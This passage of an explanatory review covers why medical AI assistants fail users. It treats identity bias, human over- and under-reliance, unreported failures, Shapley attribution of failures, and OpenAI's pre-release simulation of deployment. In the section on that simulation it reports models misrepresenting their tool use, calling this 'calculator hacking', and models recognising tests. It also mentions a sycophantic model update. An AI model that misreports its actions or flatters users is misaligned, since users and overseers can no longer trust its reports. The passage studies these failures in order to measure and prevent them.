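3. If the developer wants personalisation, a model rewrites the answer's style for the user, and a further check compares the two versions. If their meaning differs, the user gets the neutral one.

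The researchers measured how far performance for each group strays from the average:

bias = (1/n) Σ |s_i − s̄|

Here n is the number of groups, s_i is the score for group i and s̄ is the average of those scores. The table gives Llama 3.3's bias in percentage points, using only the first two steps.

| Test | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that says to ignore identity | Neutral answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
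| Common misconceptions | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| General knowledge | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.18 |

Across three models and the four tests, the method reduced bias by an average of 77%. Telling the model to ignore identity was unreliable and sometimes made the bias worse. The neutral answers were about as good as answers to requests that never mentioned an identity, with 80.5% accuracy on the misconceptions compared with 80.3%. But the bias was small to begin with, so most users would notice little difference.

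In the third step, Zhang and colleagues adapted the answers for high school students and people with PhDs. The reading level changed substantially, but the bias stayed low. When they asked the model for a different style without having it write a neutral answer first, the bias increased on two of the three tests.

The method depends on recognising which details matter. In a manual check of 500 rewritten requests, people agreed with 98.8% of the decisions. One mistake removed "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair. In a medical request, a similar mistake could remove a mention of pregnancy or age that changes the right advice.

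It also removes only identities that the user states, so it would miss the clues in the conversations that Kearney and colleagues used. It makes answers more consistent, but not necessarily more complete. If the clinic's assistant gives a taper schedule only when the request mentions a doctor, removing the credential could leave both the doctor and the patient without one.

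## How the same answer succeeds with one reader and fails with another

In the first section's example, two asthma patients read the same correct reply, and one came to the clinic while the other stayed at home. Hiding their identities from the model could not have prevented this, because it gave them both the same reply.

A reader may have to do four things with a reply:

- Notice errors. If the assistant suggests amoxicillin to someone who is allergic to penicillin, a nurse will probably know that amoxicillin is a penicillin. The patient may not.
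- Choose among suggestions. A reply that lists migraine, tension headache and bleeding around the brain leaves the reader to decide which one fits.
- Judge confidence. A model can sound equally sure when it is right and when it is wrong.
- Decide whether to act. A patient may believe that she should be seen today and still stay at home because she can't leave work.

A reader can trust a model too much or too little. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, define a rate for each mistake:

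- Over-reliance = (wrong decisions made by accepting wrong advice) / (all cases of wrong advice)
- Under-reliance = (wrong decisions made by rejecting right advice) / (all cases of right advice)

Someone who accepts every AI answer has an over-reliance of 100% and an under-reliance of zero. Most people fall somewhere between accepting every answer and rejecting every answer, and the same group can make both mistakes. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that physicians made both in an experiment with endocrinology cases.

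Outside experiments, few people seem to check what a chatbot tells them about their health. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people, including 63 who had used a chatbot for health information. Of those 63, only 12 cross-checked the information and 30 followed the advice. People were less likely to do either with a chatbot than with search engines or health websites. The survey did not establish whether the advice was right, so it can't show how often people relied on it too much or too little.

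### Where members of the public lost the right answer

Bean and colleagues measured how much of a model's medical knowledge ordinary users get by talking to it. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday health problems and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions relevant to each scenario.

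Each of the 1,298 participants used one of the three models or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. They worked through up to two scenarios each, chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. Each group produced 600 responses.

| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
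|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model's side of a conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time alone but about 69% of the time in conversation, a drop of 26 percentage points. The rate fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the participants who used models (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13).

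Much of the loss during the conversation came from what participants left out. The researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each pairing of a model and a scenario. In 16 of them, the user's opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those.

Two participants described symptoms of the same bleed around the brain, and a model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, because the two messages were very similar. StatsChat (2026), a statistics blog, points out that one participant stressed how suddenly the headache began and the other did not mention it. A sudden onset, which a doctor would have asked about, is a warning sign of such a bleed, so the model may have been responding to a real difference in the input.

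These omissions count as input failures, even though the same person wrote the message and read the answer, because the "reader" category covers only what someone does with a finished reply.

The models also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, a model began with a correct answer and added wrong ones after the user gave more details. In two others, a model focused on an unimportant term such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, the model recommended both an incomplete American phone number and Australia's emergency number.

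Readers account for the rest of the loss. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were right. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of those were right, only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions. Two participants seem to have judged the model as they would a person, and one of them explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others were more careful, including one who withheld information and later used it to test the model's suggestions.

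The scoring may exaggerate the gap between models and people. An answer counted as correct if it named any condition on the doctors' list, so a longer answer list was more likely to be marked correct. If the models named more conditions when tested alone than participants did, part of the models' advantage came from naming more conditions.

The gap was smaller for the choice of what to do next, the decision that matters most to a patient. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. Participants using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, not significantly different from the control group. Because the models were wrong nearly half the time, even a perfect reader would often have received bad advice. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

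Having one model play the patient would let a clinic look for such problems without recruiting anyone, but it may not show which scenarios people will find difficult. When Bean and colleagues used GPT-4o as the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their scores on individual scenarios had no detectable relation to those of real participants.

### What newer studies can add

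The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but these three already did well at naming conditions when given the whole scenario, so a lack of knowledge explains little of that loss. Follow-up questions about missing symptoms, and one clear recommendation at the end, could help more.

No one seems to have repeated the experiment with current models. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), experts assessed twelve of the original conversations, which came from the same old models. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) involves a newer system, which Google offered to 5,960 American adults through its health app. The study compared an ordinary chatbot with two versions of an agent that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment.

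Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to each patient than the chatbot's, and about as safe. The agents' users were also more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask. These results suggest that a more structured conversation can help. They don't show whether the gap that Bean and colleagues found has closed, because the study measured ratings and feelings rather than correct decisions, and every group used AI.

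### Medical students with the complete case

In Roemer and colleagues' trial, 68 medical students in Marburg, Germany, diagnosed three rheumatology cases in early 2025. Students with GPT-4o got the main diagnosis right 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students who could use any source except a language model.

The trial avoided most of the first loss seen in the British experiment by requiring students to enter the complete case with a standard prompt. The prompt asked for five possible diagnoses, the likelihood of each and a brief explanation. If a student left something out, the researchers asked them to enter the prompt again. Students also made their own diagnosis before they saw the model's.

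They even did better than the model alone, which was right 71.6% of the time. The published figures imply this breakdown of the group's 102 answers:

| Model's main suggestion | Student right | Student wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right (73 cases) | 65 | 8 |
| Wrong (29 cases) | 14 | 15 |

The students lost 8 right answers and corrected 14 wrong ones, a net gain of 6. More generally, let a be the model's accuracy, u the reader's under-reliance and c the share of the model's errors that the reader corrects. Then

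reader's accuracy = a(1 − u) + (1 − a)c

The reader is more accurate than the model only if (1 − a)c is greater than au, and this becomes harder as models improve. If a model is right in 95 cases out of 100, a reader with the students' under-reliance of 11% would lose about ten right answers and have only five errors to correct. Even correcting all five would leave the reader less accurate than the model.

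Roemer and colleagues report an over-reliance of 28%, or 8 of the 29 cases of wrong advice. That may understate how often students adopted a wrong suggestion, perhaps because the researchers counted only students who had given up a correct answer. Nearly all of the wrong advice concerned one patient, a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis. Before using the model, 25 of the 34 students diagnosed her correctly and one chose juvenile idiopathic arthritis, which begins in childhood. The model gave 23 students the juvenile disease as its main suggestion. Afterwards, 13 students chose it and only 18 diagnosed her correctly.

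Two students resisted the suggestion by asking the model about the age limit for the juvenile disease. They knew enough to see why the answer was doubtful, but many patients would not.

The model also raised the students' average confidence from 5.2 to 7.0 out of 10, which was close to their actual accuracy. Among students without the model, more confident answers were more often right. But after students used it, those who felt sure were no more likely to be right than those who had doubts, so confidence was no longer a useful guide to which answers needed checking.

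### Clinicians who leave out good advice

More training for the reader does not guarantee that a model will improve results. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at 16 clinics in Kenya with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma who provide much of the country's primary care. For about half of the officers, the medical records system automatically showed a language model's comments on their notes. The officers were free to ignore the comments.

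Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the model and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure with the model were 0.77 times those without it, but the confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08 includes 1, which would mean no effect. The direction probably reversed because the two groups came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the model group and 8.6% in the control group.

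The model did improve the officers' written work. Experts reviewed 2,000 consultations, and the odds of an appropriate diagnosis and of an appropriate treatment plan were each about 1.7 times as high with the model. Better plans may have had little effect on the main result because treatment rarely failed in either group. The estimates range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a modest benefit is possible.

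Officers often departed from good advice. Experts examined 1,000 of the model's most serious alerts and rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed 195 alerts fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all, and the experts considered 716 of these decisions unjustified. In at least 439 cases, officers departed from good advice without justification, since that many unjustified decisions remain after subtracting all 195 alerts followed fully and all 82 that the experts did not rate as safe and appropriate. This resembles under-reliance, though the experts judged whether each decision was justified, not whether the patient ended up with the wrong treatment.

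Fully qualified physicians showed a similar pattern with a much newer model. For *First, do NOHARM* (2025, since revised), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues built a test from real requests for advice that general doctors had sent to specialists. In April 2026 they gave 101 American physicians six cases each. The physicians could use ordinary references but no AI for two cases, chat with GPT-5.4 for two, and use anything they liked for two. Software compared their plans with lists of good and bad actions that specialists had rated, giving more weight to actions that could prevent or cause severe harm.

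Physicians did better when they could use AI, but they still scored below many AI systems working alone. They often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. Their plans would have scored higher with all of its recommendations added, beating both their actual plans and GPT-5.4 as they used it, so the physicians contributed something that the model had missed. Those who used the provided chat sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and the number of messages had no clear relation to their scores.

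Some of these omissions may not be mistakes. The grading software often counted a step as missing when a plan only implied it, and many omissions concerned counselling or follow-up, which a physician may take for granted. A patient is less able to supply missing steps, such as the taper schedule in IatroBench.

### What differs besides the reader

These four trials are not one experiment with four kinds of reader. The readers' training differs between them, but so does almost everything else.

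| Trial | Readers | What the model received | Outcome | Effect of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | Members of the public | Whatever the participant typed | Relevant condition; course of action | Worse; no significant difference |
| Roemer and colleagues | Medical students | The complete case | Main diagnosis | Much better |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Clinical officers | Notes from the consultation | Treatment failure within 14 days | No significant difference |
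| Wu and colleagues | Physicians | Whatever the physician typed | Match with specialists' ratings | Better |

The first two trials both used GPT-4o, so it is tempting to credit the students' medical training for their better results. There are at least three other possible reasons:

- The students' model always received the complete case.
- The rheumatology cases were much harder to solve without a model. In one, none of the control group found the right diagnosis, whereas the British scenarios described common conditions that people could look up.
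- The rheumatology cases came from a public teaching website, so GPT-4o may have seen them in training. Bean and colleagues wrote new scenarios to avoid this.

The outcomes also differ in how easily a reader can affect them. A student who accepts a correct diagnosis gets the answer right, but a Kenyan patient may recover even after poor advice or get worse despite good advice. The Kenyan trial therefore does not show that its clinicians used their model less effectively than the German students did.

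To isolate the reader, an experiment would have to give the same finished replies to people with different training and measure the same decision.

### Physicians and lay people rating the same replies

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, came closer to this design by holding the replies constant. They collected answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 questions posted on a Reddit medical forum. Five physicians and ten lay people rated all 90 answers without knowing which model had written them.

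The physicians saw clear differences between the three models, rating ChatGPT highest for accuracy, completeness and appropriate urgency, and lowest for potential harm. The lay people rated all three favourably, with little difference between them. They tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated those answers as more accurate and complete. For Gemini, lay people placed more trust in the answers that physicians rated as more accurate, so their judgements were somewhat related to quality.

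If these results hold more widely, a clinic could not use patients' ratings to choose the most accurate model. But physicians rated medical qualities such as accuracy, while lay people rated how trustworthy, understandable and useful each answer seemed. A patient could be right that two answers are equally easy to understand even if one is less accurate. The sample was also small, and the lay people were well educated and about 25 years old on average.

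The deployment context may have affected the ratings too. The researchers limited Claude's replies to 300 tokens, which could have made them less complete. None of the raters had to act on an answer, so the experiment doesn't show what either group would have done with the replies.

### Failures that users do not report

A developer often learns about a failure only if a user complains or corrects the model. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) estimates how often a model fails and neither happens. The study used WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish them. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled 100,000 of the English conversations, which took place in 2023 and 2024 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

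Opus found a failure in 62,557 of them. In 79% of these, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong, and in 12% the failure was visible. The remaining 9% were mixed. Potts and Sudhof call the failures without any such sign "invisible" and sort them into eight types, of which three were the most common:

- The walkaway: the user abruptly leaves without explaining why.
- The silent mismatch: the model pursues a different goal from the user's, but the reply is plausible enough that neither of them mentions it.
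- The confidence trap: the model gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it.

Only the confidence trap clearly involves over-reliance. A user who walks away may have noticed the error and given up, in which case the failure would be invisible to the developer but not to the user. In addition, the user sent only one message in 63% of the conversations, so there was no later message in which to complain. Among longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. The 79% figure therefore measures how many failures go unreported and overestimates how many go unnoticed.

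Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development. Potts and Sudhof suggest that programmers are often experts who can spot a mistake and are willing to point it out. Code is also easier to check than most other answers, because a crash makes an error obvious even to someone who would have missed it reading the code.

Opus and GPT-5.4 agreed well on whether and how a conversation had failed when both worked from the same summary of its features (Cohen's kappa of 0.84), but less well when they read the conversations directly (0.62). The shared summary probably removed many of their disagreements about what had happened, so the higher figure doesn't show that the labels were correct.

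To see whether the findings still held, the revised version of the paper replaced the original replies in 2,000 single-message conversations with new ones from two OpenAI models (GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1) and two Anthropic models (Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6). The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10% for the newer models. This is strong evidence of progress, though Opus also graded its own replies and may have missed errors it was prone to make.

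Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but the test was almost certain to produce that result because the original users never saw the new replies and so couldn't object to them.

In the new replies, Sonnet 4.6 answered without asking a needed clarifying question in 21.7% of cases, compared with 39.5% for the original models. It also gave more than the user had asked for in 27.9% of cases, up from 17.2%. Asking these questions could recover some of the symptoms that Bean and colleagues' participants left out, but the extra material could make it harder for readers to choose among a model's suggestions. Measuring the combined effect would require real users to read the new replies and then make a decision.

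## Finding which factor caused a failure

The simplest way to find the cause of a failure is to change one factor, hold the others fixed and see whether the failure remains. The clinic can do this by sending the asthma patient's message through last month's harness enough times to make chance an unlikely explanation.

A tester can add one change to the working version or undo one change in the failing version, and the two tests can give different results. Suppose the clinic has both the faulty label search and the cheaper model from the first section, either of which is enough to turn TODAY into ROUTINE. If the clinic repairs only the label search, the cheaper model still outputs ROUTINE. If it only goes back to the better model, the label search still finds "routine" in the reply. Undoing one change at a time would therefore wrongly suggest that neither causes the failure. The tester would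 find both causes by adding each change separately to the working version.

Other changes cause harm only in combination. Each training change in the sycophantic GPT-4o update had looked beneficial on its own beforehand. In such a case, testing each change alone reveals no problem, and removing one from the combination is more informative.

Comparing failure rates in live use before and after a change gives even weaker evidence of the cause, because other factors rarely stay the same. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* tracked how often several OpenAI models misbehaved in ChatGPT. For the median kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of this variation.

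### Testing every combination

A full factorial design tests every combination of the factors' settings. Three factors need 2³ = 8 conditions if each has two settings, or 3³ = 27 if each has three. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) used 27 conditions to vary the format, persona and urgency of coding prompts.

Suppose the clinic extends its assistant to a nursing home without changing the model. The messages now describe residents' problems, a new harness handles them, and care workers read the replies instead of patients. A failure is a wrong decision by the reader. The clinic tests all eight combinations on written cases, with different people in each condition:

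| What is new | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% |
| Inputs | 10% |
| Context | 6% |
| Reader | 12% |
| Inputs and context | 20% |
| Inputs and reader | 22% |
| Context and reader | 14% |
| All three | 40% |

The failure rate is 36 percentage points higher in the nursing home. Changing only the inputs adds 6 points, changing only the context adds 2, and changing only the reader adds 8, so the separate changes explain only 16 of the 36 points. A tester who simply added these effects together would have expected a failure rate of 20%.

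The other 20 points come from interaction effects. To find the interaction between inputs and context, we subtract the baseline and the two single effects from the rate with both changes:

20 − (4 + 6 + 2) = 8 points

The same calculation gives 4 points for inputs and reader and 0 for context and reader. For the three-way interaction, we subtract everything found so far from the final rate:

40 − (4 + 16 + 12) = 8 points

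Inputs and context might interact because the new harness cuts off long messages. Patients' messages are short, so this does little harm at the clinic, but care workers may put the most urgent symptom at the end of a long account. Neither the long messages nor the cut-off would look very dangerous alone.

*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* defines the three-way interaction more broadly, as everything the baseline and single effects don't account for. This would make the clinic's three-way interaction 20 points, although 12 of those come from pairs of factors. The broader figure is useful for showing that the single tests missed something, but it doesn't identify which combination the clinic should examine.

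Interactions also take more data to measure than single effects. With 200 independent trials in each condition, the standard error for the effect of inputs alone is about 2.5 points. For the three-way interaction, it is about 7 points because the errors in all eight rates contribute to it. An estimated interaction of 8 points could therefore easily be due to chance. With 1,000 trials per condition, the interaction's standard error falls to about 3 points, but the clinic would need 8,000 first-time readings.

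Sometimes the separate effects of each factor are enough to explain a failure, without interactions between them. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five agent components (planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and self-reflection). On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.233 out of 1 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five components, averaged over ten repetitions. A formula with one fixed effect per component and no interactions explained 91.6% of the variation in the 32 scores, even though the drop looks like interference between components. Adding the ten pairwise interactions improved the fit only slightly and worsened predictions for combinations left out of the fitting.

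That result depends heavily on tools. Every combination with tools scored at least 0.142, and none without them scored above 0.099, so a formula that captured little except the effect of tools would still fit well. The formula also describes only one model. Adding self-reflection to tools lowered the 8B model's score by 0.040 on average, but raised a 70B model's score by 0.072 in the one repetition Liu ran. If the 70B result holds up, the model and the harness interact strongly enough to reverse the advice about self-reflection.

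### Dividing the added failures

A clinic may still want one figure for each factor. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) calculate these figures in *Why did the Model Fail?* using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. They treat the changes as the members and the added failures as the winnings.

The rule introduces the changes one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much each adds when its turn comes. A factor's share is its average over all the orders. In the nursing home, the three changes have six orders:

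| Order of changes | Inputs add | Context adds | Reader adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, context, reader | 6 | 10 | 20 |
| Inputs, reader, context | 6 | 18 | 12 |
| Context, inputs, reader | 14 | 2 | 20 |
| Context, reader, inputs | 26 | 2 | 8 |
| Reader, inputs, context | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| Reader, context, inputs | 26 | 2 | 8 |
| Average | 14.7 | 8.7 | 12.7 |

For larger problems it is easier to work with sets than with orders. Let v(S) be the failures added when only the changes in set S are present, and let n be the number of changes. The share of change d is

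share(d) = (1/n) Σ [v(S with d) − v(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

The sum covers every set S that excludes d, including the empty set, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets that are the same size as S. For inputs, this gives (1/3) × [6 + (14 + 10)/2 + 26] = 14.7.

The shares always add up to the total loss, here 36 points before rounding. A change that never affects the failure rate gets zero, and a change that reduces failures on average gets a negative share. The same rule can divide a score instead of a failure rate. In Liu's HotpotQA experiment, tools had a share of +0.177 and planning had −0.029, so adding planning lowered the score on average across the combinations.

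Shapley shares also solve the order problem that arose when splitting a loss between the mix of inputs and the right answers. Cai and colleagues avoided choosing an order by comparing both relations between inputs and right answers on a shared set of inputs, but their method separates only those two sources. The Shapley rule can handle any number of sources, although each added source doubles the number of combinations.

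### What the shares conceal

The shares are averages over situations that the clinic isn't in. It already has all three changes, and it probably wants to know how many failures it would prevent by undoing one of them:

| Factor | Added when changed alone | Shapley share | Prevented when restored alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 6 | 14.7 | 26 |
| Context | 2 | 8.7 | 18 |
| Reader | 8 | 12.7 | 20 |
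| Total | 16 | 36 | 64 |

The last column adds up to more than 36 because undoing either factor in an interaction removes the whole interaction, so it is counted under both. Context has the smallest share, less than a quarter of the loss, but restoring the old harness would prevent half of the added failures. Restoring it may also be the only practical remedy, since the clinic can't choose the residents' symptoms or replace the care workers.

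The shares also don't show how much of the loss comes from interactions. If inputs, context and reader added 14.7, 8.7 and 12.7 points without interacting, the shares would not change, but restoring the harness would prevent only 8.7 points of failures instead of 18.

*Shapley Sets* (2023) uses the function X₁ + 2X₂X₃ to illustrate the problem. If all three variables change from 0 to 1, the function rises from 0 to 3, and each variable gets a share of 1. But changing only X₁ back lowers the result by 1, while changing only X₂ or only X₃ back lowers it by 2. The paper proposes giving X₂ and X₃ one joint share, which at least shows that they work together.

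The shares also depend on how the factors are divided. Suppose the new harness contains two edits that do harm only when both are present, and the clinic counts them as separate changes. The failure rates stay the same, but the two edits' combined share rises to 11.3, while the inputs' share falls to 12.7 and the reader's to 12.0, because each edit now gets its own part of every interaction. A report that lists five harness settings and one "reader" factor could therefore make the harness look more important just because it divides the harness more finely.

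*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) advises against using Shapley shares to explain which variables matter to a model, except in narrow settings where the shares have a clear meaning. They have one in the clinic's experiment because every entry is a measured failure rate. But each share is an average over the orders in which the factors could be changed, so the clinic should publish all eight rates beside the shares.

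### Losses that nobody can rerun

The clinic could run all eight combinations because it controlled the test. A hospital can't make its patients older while keeping everything else about them the same. Zhang and colleagues instead estimate the result of such a change by reweighting existing records. If older patients are twice as common in the new setting, each older patient in the old data counts roughly twice as much. The model's average error on the reweighted data estimates what its error would be if only age had shifted.

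This method works only if the old data contains every kind of patient found in the new setting. It also needs a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which others, because the same data can fit different explanations. Suppose a disease and its main symptom both become more common. The loss of accuracy should be attributed to the disease rate if the disease causes the symptom, but to the symptom if whatever the symptom measures causes the disease. The model loses the same accuracy in both cases, and data from the two settings generally can't show which explanation is right.

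A wrong causal graph can give misleading results. Feng and colleagues found in a simulation that a method could attach high importance to a hypothetical shift that was inconsistent with the true causes. Zhang and colleagues think shares from a wrong graph may still be reasonable, though more scattered, because one change in a cause appears as separate changes in everything it influences.

Researchers tried the method on a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. They trained the model on data from hospitals in the US Midwest, leaving out some older patients, and tested it on hospitals in the South. The Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, rose by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to the age shift. When the researchers trained a new model with older patients added to the data, the performance loss between the regions shrank by 36.6%.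 The two percentages need not match, because the first describes the old model and the second compares it with the new one.

That experiment confirms that the method can detect a shift the researchers created. It is weaker evidence that the method explained the rest of the loss correctly, because nobody knew the right attribution. In a second case, models that detect tumours in microscope images lost accuracy when moved between five hospitals. The method attributed most of this loss to changes in the images rather than in the relation between images and diagnoses. This fits earlier findings that training models to handle different kinds of image improves their accuracy on the same data.

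A fault in the software that records people's details can also look like a change in the people, as it did when two hospitals extracted data on emergency visits differently. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which customers will cancel. If recorded listening time falls, customers may be listening less, which makes them more likely to cancel. Or a database fault may have replaced some of their listening time with zeros, in which case they are no more likely to cancel than before.

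The researchers simulated both situations and estimated the model's current F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises missed cases and false alarms. One method assumed that the customers had changed, and another assumed that only the records had changed. The table compares each method's average error with the error from assuming that F1 had not changed.

| What really changed | Assume no change | Assume customers changed | Assume records changed |
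|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each of the two methods worked well when its assumption was right, but gave a worse estimate than doing nothing when that assumption was wrong. Neither method helped when both sources had changed.

Leest and colleagues therefore estimate the two changes separately, using records of what the software did, such as whether a database lookup succeeded and how old the data was. They reproduce each known fault on older data for which the right answers are available, and reweight that data to resemble current customers. They can then restore one part of the software and leave everything else as it is now. They call the resulting improvement the repair gain, which is shown in the last column of the nursing-home table.

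Separating the sources generally improved the estimates, but in the main experiments the researchers assumed that someone had already identified each fault. The clinic would have to save the exact prompt, the model version and the harness version with every request. Without them, it couldn't tell a truncated message from a short one.

### Replaying conversations before release

A developer about to replace a model wants to change only the weights and see which failures follow. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI does this with real conversations:

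1. Take a recent conversation with the current model, with identifying information removed.
2. Cut it off after one of the user's messages. What remains is the opening, which may already include several exchanges.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Use another model to check the reply for known kinds of misbehaviour, and look for new kinds.
5. After release, measure the same misbehaviour in real conversations and compare.

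The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content, invented facts and lying about tool use. The sample included only users who allowed OpenAI to use their data, and excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files.

The openings also made the test look real. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For traditional tests, the figure was close to 100%.

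### How good were the forecasts?

OpenAI reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 7 or 15. Across nine kinds of forbidden content, the simulation also correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases where the real rate changed by at least half. OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that had previously caused trouble, was right in 7 of those cases.

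The researchers had registered the hypothesis that, for GPT-5.4, the simulation would beat a much simpler forecast that each rate would stay where it had been under GPT-5.2. The data did not support this. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was not significantly better (p = 0.66). Many rates had barely changed, and where they had changed by less than half, the simple forecast was usually more accurate. The simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 cases with larger changes, but a developer doesn't know before release which cases those will be.

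The hypothesis that the simulation would beat the existing test was better supported (p = 0.047), but the researchers corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the results and say the finding should not count as confirmation. The remaining hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehaviour in more than about 0.003% of replies, and the researchers found none.

After GPT-5.4 came out, the researchers improved the simulation and made new forecasts, which they froze before looking at the outcomes. This prevented them from fitting the forecasts to the results, but OpenAI could not have used those forecasts to decide whether to release the model.

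### Openings or environment?

A forecast can go wrong because people start different conversations with the new model, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use, such as how tools respond. To separate these errors, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 in the simulation twice, once on openings from GPT-5.2's conversations and once on openings from its own. Call the resulting rates of misbehaviour A and B, and the real rate R. Then

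A/R = (A/B) × (B/R)

A/R is the full error in the forecast. A/B is the error from changed openings, because simulations A and B differ only in their openings. B/R is the error from the environment, because B's openings come from the right deployment.

The errors can partly cancel. If A is 10, B is 5 and R is 20, the old openings double the estimate and the environment cuts it to a quarter, so the forecast is half the true rate. This makes the simulation look more faithful than it is.

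The largest errors came mainly from the environment. The worst was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been wrong by a factor of only 3.2. The researchers suspect that most of the environment error came from generating the simulated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a difference they have since addressed.

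The largest error remaining with a perfect environment is estimated at about 2.5 times. That estimate comes from changing the openings inside the imperfect simulation. Nobody could measure the effect of the old openings in the real environment, so an interaction between the openings and the environment would go unnoticed. For example, if the simulated browser rarely gave GPT-5.4 a chance to misuse it, changing the openings might have had little effect in the simulation but a larger one in ChatGPT.

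Openings matter more when they come from a very different source. When the researchers repeated the test with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from 1.75 times to 2.44 times. In 63.9% of comparisons, the older chats still predicted which of two models would misbehave more often, so an outside auditor could learn something from them.

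Agents are harder to simulate because their tools act on files and websites that change, and running an unreleased model on real systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead used a language model to simulate the tools' responses. In a trial with about 120,000 coding tasks from its own staff, another model compared a real run with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. At first it chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

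OpenAI has since used the approach to assess a stronger model. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The overview doesn't compare the simulation's forecast with later use.

According to OpenAI, the method can't measure failures that occur in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages. It also stops after one reply, so it can't detect a failure that begins when a person misreads a sound answer.

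### Whether a result survives another harness

Shapley shares and deployment simulation both explain the difference between two particular settings. Generalizability theory addresses the wider question of how far a score from one set of conditions would hold under others that the tester considers equally acceptable. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies it to language models that grade students' language. Conditions that could have been different, such as prompts and runs, are called facets.

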